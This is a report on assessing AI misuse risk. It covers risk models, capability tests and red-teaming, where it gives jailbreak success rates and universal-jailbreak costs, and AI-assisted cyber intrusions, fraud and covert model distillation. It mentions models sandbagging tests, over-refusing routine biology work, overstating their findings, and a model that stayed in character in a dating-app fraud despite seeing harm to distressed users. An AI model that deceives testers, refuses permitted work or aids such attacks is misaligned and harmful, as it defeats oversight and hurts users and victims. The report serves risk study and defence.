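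They consider their firmest conclusion to be that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion, a threshold taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. The law applies that figure to a single incident, while they apply it to the total harm over a year. With a baseline of $500 billion, an AI model that increased cybercrime by just 0.2% would reach the threshold. The conclusion is robust mainly because the threshold is so low, and such a threshold would do little to separate dangerous AI models from fairly harmless ones.

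The same researchers declined to estimate the harm from biological misuse. The formula is just as easy to write, but there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to check any of its terms against experience. No existing test was widely validated, relevant to the whole path to harm, and hard enough that models did not already score near the maximum. Leaving the number out was better than guessing, because readers tend to remember a figure longer than its caveats.

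For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts to estimate the damage from worms if AI that could help develop them were widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of total expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. This probability is useful because expected damage alone doesn't show how likely a rare disaster is.

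Asking experts directly for the total risk may also be more accurate than multiplying factors, since they can use everything they know about an AI model instead of only its benchmark scores. But it reveals less about why they disagree. GovAI's experts also differed over which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most, so experts can agree that a danger is large and still disagree about what to do. A sensible compromise would be to ask the same experts for both the total and the factors, and investigate when the total doesn't match the product of the factors.

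Other approaches give up some of this detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts estimate how severe the harm from 24 types of AI risk might be over five years. These estimates help governments compare misuse with other dangers, but a developer cannot use them to work out how much risk one new AI model would add. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit set in advance. Unlike SaferAI's current risk models, the network includes defences, but a standard Bayesian network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

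*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates risk by multiplying an AI model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common and how severe the problem is in practice. Its stated goal is "not predictive precision but structural clarity", meaning an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is a realistic aim for most of the estimates published so far.

### Checking the estimates

Testing a model of catastrophic risk in the usual way would mean waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent, but parts of it can be tested sooner. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift trials before the results are known. One of their ransomware models also predicts that each criminal will carry out many more attacks once AI can complete all of BountyBench, an increase that security firms should be able to see. Even then, it would be hard to prove that AI caused the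 increase, because AI models, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time.

The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine forecasts from several models. People have more reason to trust risk estimates when models with different assumptions produce similar results. When the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter.

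Combining risk models does not remove an error they all share. SaferAI's estimates all start from benchmark scores. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that uses the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in a risk model that included it.

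## Capability tests and red-teaming

Benchmarks and other tests of AI models are easy to misread because they can measure different things: whether a model can do a harmful task, whether it will do it when asked, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them. A model may be able to write malicious software, refuse every plain request for it, and still produce it for a more persistent user.

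### Three questions and their methods

Automated capability evaluations test whether a model can do a task. Developers give the model a fixed list of problems and a program marks the answers, so they can easily repeat the test on every new model. Zhang gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures, and SecureBio's VCT has 322 questions, written by virologists, on practical laboratory know-how. A fixed list cannot reproduce how a real user tries something, sees what went wrong and asks again.

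Expert red-teaming is better for finding out whether a model will help and how useful its help would be. Experts in the field play an adversary, choose their own requests and follow up on the answers. They can also reach conclusions that are hard to express as a score. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model speeds up research but cannot produce truly novel ideas.

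In safeguard testing, people or programs try to get past a model's protections and count how often they succeed. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures this separately from a model's willingness to comply with plain requests. It gives each model a "naïve safety" score for its answers to plain requests, then adds jailbreaks and scores the model again. The difference between the scores shows how much less safe the model's answers are when users try to get past its protections.

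Refusals can make the results of a capability test hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are left out. LatchBio, a biology software company, leaves refusals out of its main score because counting them would penalise a model for its safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the 75% may still overstate the model's ability if the refused questions were also the hardest. Testers can avoid the problem if the developer gives them access to a version of the model without its safeguards.

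### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to imitate attackers and find weaknesses in classified computer systems.

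Red-teaming can also mean challenging a plan. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli analysts agreed unanimously that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence later set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

AI developers have mostly adopted the first kind, in which testers attack a finished system. In an early example from 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from language models and published a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), both studies looked for problems such as offensive language and leaks of personal information, so they reveal little about whether those models could have helped with an intrusion or a weapon. In 2023, the hacker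 conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

### Planning an exercise and choosing testers

Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to settle before a red-teaming exercise, including which version of the model they will test, which safeguards will be active, what threat model they will use and how much risk they would accept. The answers limit what organisers can conclude from the results. For example, a company that tests its chatbot with the filters on learns little about what would happen if it published the model's weights.

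The choice of testers affects what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Subject experts had fewer limits, and two of the exercises continued for six or seven months before release. A company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking its product, and outsiders who recommend it usually can't force the company to comply.

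Outside testers often specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists, among others, SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for computer attacks, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. It also describes an arrangement in which evaluators may publish their findings independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them. This review keeps dangerous details from being published, but it also lets the company remove embarrassing findings.

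### Scoring, fixing and retesting

Scale AI, which sells testing to AI developers, described its own method in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published on 24 November 2026. The account recommends writing down what counts as a violation before testing starts, because otherwise two reviewers can disagree about whether the same conversation is a problem.

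Scale's graders score the request before they read the answer, so that a harmless answer doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A finished program brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to do the programming and needs only a target. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

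This does not fully distinguish penetration testers from criminals. Scale scores a request by what it asks for, regardless of the user's claimed job, so helping a genuine tester who names a client could count as a critical failure. A stricter rule for named targets is still sensible, because a company can give verified professionals separate access.

Wrongly refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Scale writes requests on the same topic in four versions and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Without this check, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Wrongful refusals would do a lot of harm in cybersecurity, where most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would refuse nine malicious requests and 999 legitimate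 ones.

A model can refuse often without reliably distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares refusals on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. The test is hard because the hazards were disguised, but a model with these results obstructs biologists' work while providing little protection.

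Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem found in a red-teaming exercise, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix works and has not caused new problems. OpenAI describes doing something similar for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds matter because a developer can fix every known jailbreak without making new ones much harder to find.

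Retesting should also continue after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from day to day, and interprets this as evidence that companies are modifying the models' safeguards. A published result may therefore describe safeguards that no longer exist, or omit ones added since.

### How well safeguards hold

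In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. A language model judged the answers, marking one as a violation if it was oriented toward offense and specific enough to act on. The worst-scoring model, an open-weight one, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

A model with an overall failure rate below 1% can still have a serious weakness. Scale's prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics, which makes 160 combinations. If the prompts were spread evenly, each combination would have about 12, and a model could fail all 12 in one combination, which is all an attacker needs, and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.6%. Each test was also a single request and answer, although Scale recommends testing models as coding agents that write and run programs.

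Even 44% is not an upper limit for the open-weight model, because users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Its capabilities therefore matter more than how often it refuses.

Gray Swan, another company that sells testing, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models on these tests. In early December 2026 it showed the following rates for three models released in November:

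| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even if a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can make success likely. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts on the chemical test would succeed at least once about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the first few can close the account, so monitoring matters even when a model refuses 98 or 99 requests in 100.

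In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July, the non-profit FAR.AI (2026) measured the safeguards of four then-current models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. It looked for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, so a skilled one might spend less.

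The three sets of results cannot be combined into one ranking because the testers used different models, attacks and definitions of failure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. However, all three sets of results suggest that safeguards vary greatly between developers.

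Scale and Gray Swan also have a commercial interest in their findings. Alarming results create demand for testing, but a testing firm may not want to embarrass its customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a new model. Gray Swan says it publishes every result on its tracker. It has good reason to keep the test questions private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

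### What a clean result can show

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). His testimony was about superintelligent AI and human extinction, but Zhang applies the point to the misuse of today's models. The logic is similar, because one successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed.

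Krueger's claim is too strong for weak models. If a model cannot write a short working program, developers can conclude, without testing every possible request, that it won't carry out a sophisticated intrusion by itself. Developers used to rely on this kind of argument, but it applies less often as models improve.

At the same hearing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed that an outside authority should confirm that AI products are safe before companies sell them, as with medicines. If Krueger is right, no test could confirm this for the most capable systems, and the rule would amount to a ban on them. But drug trials estimate how often a medicine causes harm, without proving that it never does. Tests of safeguards can similarly estimate how often the safeguards fail.

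Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If attackers made 10,000 similar attempts, a rate just under 1% would still give them nearly 100 successes.

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Automated testing makes this practical, but only if a program can also judge the answers reliably.

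The attempts must also be independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and all ten versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 9.5%.

The hardest condition to meet is that test attempts resemble what real attackers would do. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who do not look for the circumstances in which the medicine fails, attackers search for a model's weak points and share what they find. An attack missing from the testers' list may therefore succeed more often than the average for the attacks they tried.

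Red-teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill. In Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against various models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A team of three contestants chosen at random would have had a 40% chance of including no one who had succeeded. Some of those who failed may have made little effort, so the contest does not measure skill alone. FAR.AI found that, for some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A test that finds no vulnerabilities therefore means little unless the testers describe their experience and how long they tried.

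### When developers cannot rule out a capability

Capability tests can also give false reassurance when they fail to bring out everything a model can do, for instance because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. This is called "under-elicitation", and it means that a test result is only a lower limit on the model's ability. According to Zhang, OpenAI's policy is to account for this by approximating the high end of what threat actors could get out of a model, and Microsoft's is to allow for the resources those actors would have.

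As models have improved, many tests have become too easy. In OpenAI's August 2025 assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test of practical biological knowledge. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, such as the cybersecurity test Cybench, can no longer measure the limits of their ability.

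When models score near the maximum on a capability test, their developers can no longer point to low scores to rule out danger. But high scores do not prove that a model is dangerous. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, most of the novices who had models with extensive biological knowledge still failed.

Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". In a passage quoted in LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had also saturated most of its tests for the ability to automate AI research, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the next level.

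In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections but that its system for deciding had broken down. He argued that the company could no longer learn much from formal tests, so it was relying on overall impressions. He also thought that every other developer's system was worse. Outsiders find expert judgement much harder to check than a benchmark, though it is not necessarily less accurate.

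The same thing happened in cybersecurity that August. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, which includes models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In response, it expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls. This was reasonable given the uncertainty about what the model could do, but it makes the decision depend more on safeguard tests, which are also hard to interpret when they find no problems. The same response would be much weaker for an open-weight model.

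### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk came close to "security theatre", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They objected that companies and governments were relying on the term "red-teaming" when it had no agreed meaning, but they did not say that the practice was useless.

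A review of six red-teaming exercises, including ones for GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, found that all six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the published accounts gave specific examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost of the exercise. The researchers often could not tell whether the company had fixed the problems adequately.

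They also reviewed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, which they thought deserved more attention. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. They count producing phishing material as unacceptable in any context, but penetration testers send phishing emails with their clients' permission.

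The evidence on releases has changed since 2024. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, and FAR.AI mentions a leading developer that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Testing can therefore affect a release, though these cases do not show how much red-teaming contributed. The original finding was also limited because Feffer and colleagues could study only what companies had disclosed, and companies are less likely to publish reports on models they abandon.

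*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red-teaming works. Drawing on the team's experience, it argues that the practice goes beyond model benchmarks because it imitates real attacks on whole products. Feffer and colleagues partly agree, since in all six of their cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to use red-teaming, but not to treat it as proof of safety.

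Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming starts too late. They want red teams to question a project from its beginning, including whether it needs AI at all and how someone might use the product to harm people. They also agree that red-teaming is only for show if nobody acts on the findings. Their proposal would revive the older practice of challenging plans, and it might catch misuse that no test of a finished model would reveal. It would also be harder to audit, because a company can show how many attacks it ran more easily than it can show that it took an objection seriously.

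FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards partly addresses the complaint about vague criteria. It sets out attacks that a leading model should withstand using only defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors can already stop. A regulator could use such a standard to reject poorly protected models without having to judge any model safe.

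## Digital security: intrusion, fraud and the search for software flaws

Computer crime leaves records with victims, police and AI companies, so it is a good area in which to check old predictions about misuse. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues listed eight ways in which AI might change digital security:

- Fraudsters automate social engineering, using personalised messages and chatbots that win people's trust.
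- Attackers find software flaws faster.
- Hacking tools choose targets, avoid detection and respond to defenders with less human help.
- Criminals automate routine work, such as processing payments and talking to ransomware victims.
- Criminals use machine learning to pick out victims who are rich and likely to pay.
- Crowds of programs that behave like human visitors overwhelm a website.
- Attackers corrupt or deceive the AI systems that other people use.
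- Someone copies a company's AI model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs.

At the time, the evidence came from researchers' demonstrations. One security firm, for example, had built a program that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests and got many of them to click on a link. The group knew of no documented case of a criminal or government using AI in an attack, but warned that such attacks would be hard to recognise. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents thought that attackers would use AI within a year.

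### Intrusions in which AI did most of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

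The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one phase, the model worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If human effort were the only limit, a team that handed over 80 to 90% of its work could run five to ten times as many operations.

The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. People also chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead with each break-in and what to steal. Those decisions take little time, but the campaign depended on them.

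According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company's public report does not give the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

By September 2026, Anthropic had described several more campaigns, and the attackers ranged from a state espionage group to one person. The first row of this table shows the 2025 case.

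| Attacker | Work done by AI | Outcome | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached | High confidence, evidence not published |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Part of every stage, while people chose each target | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked group |
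| Criminals who steal data and demand payment | Nearly all the work in one operation | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective |
| Chinese-speaking group | Research and data collection that ran unattended | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three breached | Operators probably in Changsha, sponsor unclear |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Agents that researched targets and checked findings | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Language known, identity not published |

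The Changsha case shows how hard it can be to classify an attacker. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched a state's interests. But two of the group's members were undergraduates, and Anthropic found that they aimed their hands-on intrusions mainly at victims in China. They may have been working for a government, practising for jobs in the security industry, or both.

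More automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Automation mainly lets an attacker work faster and attack more targets at once, but the damage depends on which organisation the attacker gets into and what it holds.

### Do attackers still need skill?

Anthropic's cases are good evidence that a few capable people can now do the work of many. They are weaker evidence for its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because the attackers already had relevant skills. The Russian-speaking group already worked like a professional service. The Changsha students were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. Even the hacktivist knew enough to design specialised tools and direct several agents. The study of underground forums similarly found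 that only people who were already skilled used AI coding tools effectively.

The hacktivist is still a serious warning, because a threat model limited to organised groups would not have covered this attacker. One person stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including the records of party donors and members, and combined it with earlier leaks in a database of tens of millions of rows. The hacktivist used it to build a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name.

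Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a more typical picture. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malicious software. The most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how well they organised AI into a working operation.

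Orchestrating AI agents is a different skill from knowing how to break into a network. This supports Zhang's decision to rate an attacker's ability with AI separately from their knowledge of the field. Developers who test only whether a model can teach hacking to a novice may overlook attackers who know little about hacking but are good at managing agents.

### What a developer cannot see

All these cases come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. In the 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that attackers were using other leading models in similar ways. This is likely, but Anthropic cannot confirm it from its own records, or tell how many attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them.

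Anthropic chose the September cases because they were the most notable and novel, so they are not a random sample even of Claude's misuse. An increase in published cases could mean that attackers are using AI more, that Anthropic has become better at catching them, or that it has decided to publish more.

The attackers in the September cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger models' safeguards, and the general public has no access to Mythos. Because the published record shows what attackers achieved with weaker models, it probably understates what they could do with the strongest ones.

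Anthropic has commercial reasons to show that AI is powerful and that the company catches abuse. Its accounts of what happened on its own service are still credible, partly because they include embarrassing failures. Its claims about cybercrime as a whole need support from other sources, and the best independent figures are on fraud.

### Fraud

The 2018 forecast of chatbots that win trust through long conversations has come true on a large scale. Anthropic found that an app studio based in China was running more than 20 dating apps whose users mostly talked to AI but believed that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 messages per user. The studio charged users to continue talking.

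Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might eventually pass as people in video calls too. This studio still hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to take video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem genuine.

The case also shows that filters that check one conversation at a time can miss this kind of fraud. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play because neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the user was being harmed but stayed in character. Some of those users had mentioned serious illness or distress.

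National statistics suggest that AI-related fraud is substantial but still a small share of the total. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, counts 22,364 AI-related cases in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The FBI received over a million complaints of all kinds that year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the total losses at $21 billion.

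| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | Over $19 million | 2% |
| Fraudulent business emails | $3.0 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| All internet crime | $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The low share for business emails may be an undercount, because AI can easily write a convincing message and victims usually can't tell who or what wrote it. A faked video of a celebrity is easier to recognise afterwards. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Some could also be too high, because the FBI counts complaints that contain "AI-related information", which might include a scam that merely advertised an AI trading product.

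beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses at $148 billion in total and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation scaled them up in the same way. Its estimate accounts for victims who never report their losses, but it is not independent evidence of AI's share.

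The FBI's phishing figures show a change that Brundage and colleagues would have expected. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127. This is consistent with fraudsters sending fewer crude messages and more targeted, effective ones. But a few very large thefts could produce the same average, and the totals don't show that AI was the cause.

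Voice cloning, also forecast in 2018, has caused smaller recorded losses. Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money.

### AI systems as targets

Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from and to exploit weaknesses in AI-based defences. Criminals have since attacked AI companies and their customers simply to steal access to the models.

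Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies. The criminal tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, then tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal mainly wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

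Criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys make it less effective to check who customers are before giving them access, because the misuse appears to come from an honest customer who has already passed the check.

Attempts to copy models have become far larger. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, using the other model's answers as examples. This is normal when the other model's owner agrees. Anthropic says several Chinese AI companies did it to Claude covertly, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. OpenAI and Google have also reported covert distillation. Anthropic states its attributions with high confidence, but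 they deserve some caution because it competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders cannot examine its logs.

The 2018 forecast was that attackers would work out a model's parameters. Distillation copies abilities without recovering the parameters, but the commercial result is similar. Whether it counts as malicious use is debatable, since a company that wants a better product may not intend to compromise anyone's security. Distillation still matters for misuse because the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, it also helped a model gain dangerous abilities even when few of the copied exchanges were about dangerous subjects.

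One of these campaigns shows how safeguards can redirect an attacker instead of stopping them. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less well protected.

### Finding flaws that people had missed

The best models score highly on the hacking puzzles in Cybench, which suggests that models can now do much of what the intrusion cases describe. But these puzzles have known answers, so they do not test whether a model can find a flaw that nobody knows about. Results on real software and unbroken ciphers are better evidence of that ability.

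Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried. Attackers have had some success with weaker models. The Changsha group had Claude search for flaws around the clock, and one of the group's projects produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, though only in its own laboratory.

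Mythos Preview also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message or a piece of software and that nobody has altered it. Future quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 NIST asked cryptographers to propose new ones. HAWK's designers include researchers from Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had already passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

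One Anthropic researcher and a group of Mythos agents found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The idea came from two agents. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

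The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker but had not established whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and that would remove much of its appeal.

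Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers helped verify the attack and that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July. The designers have since withdrawn the scheme, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product had to change.

This work is dual use, since the same 60 hours would have been equally valuable to someone who wanted to forge signatures. The result was beneficial because the people who found the flaw reported it, and because they found it before anyone relied on HAWK. Access to the model was a more important barrier than cost, which would not have protected the scheme for long. The criminal who later attacked the AI companies had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim, so $100,000 could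 be a reasonable investment for such a person.

People might have found the flaw without AI. They have broken other candidates late in NIST's competitions, including one that could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK case shows that AI can contribute to this work at expert level, and that a company can now buy such a discovery for less than a year of a specialist's time might cost.

Other results suggest that AI models can find attacks on schemes besides HAWK. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800, although the full cipher remains secure. The Hacker News also describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers from Anthropic and several universities released in July. Five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength ones.

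### Forecasts that came late and problems nobody listed

Brundage and colleagues were broadly right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. They covered technology they thought plausible by early 2023, and Anthropic disclosed the first largely autonomous attack campaign nearly three years later, in November 2025. They had also allowed that AI might take some time to surpass human hackers. The Black Hat respondents were probably further off, although secret or unrecognised attacks could have happened earlier.

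The most dramatic digital scenario in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has not happened. In it, software companies are the first to use AI to find flaws, and criminals follow a year or two later with ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025. Complaints greatly undercount attacks, but not by enough to miss infections on that scale.

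Criminals have automated only some of their routine work. AI agents sort stolen data and help to build online shops for stolen payment cards, but Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and making money from what they stole. Similarly, earlier discussions of AI on the forum Dread hardly ever concerned extracting the money. The campaigns in the table include no clear example of a website overwhelmed by human-like programs, or of software that estimates victims' wealth, so these two forecasts are more untested than refuted.

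The 2018 list also omits several things that turned out to matter:

- Criminals steal and resell access to AI itself.
- Attackers lose time to false reports from their own AI tools.
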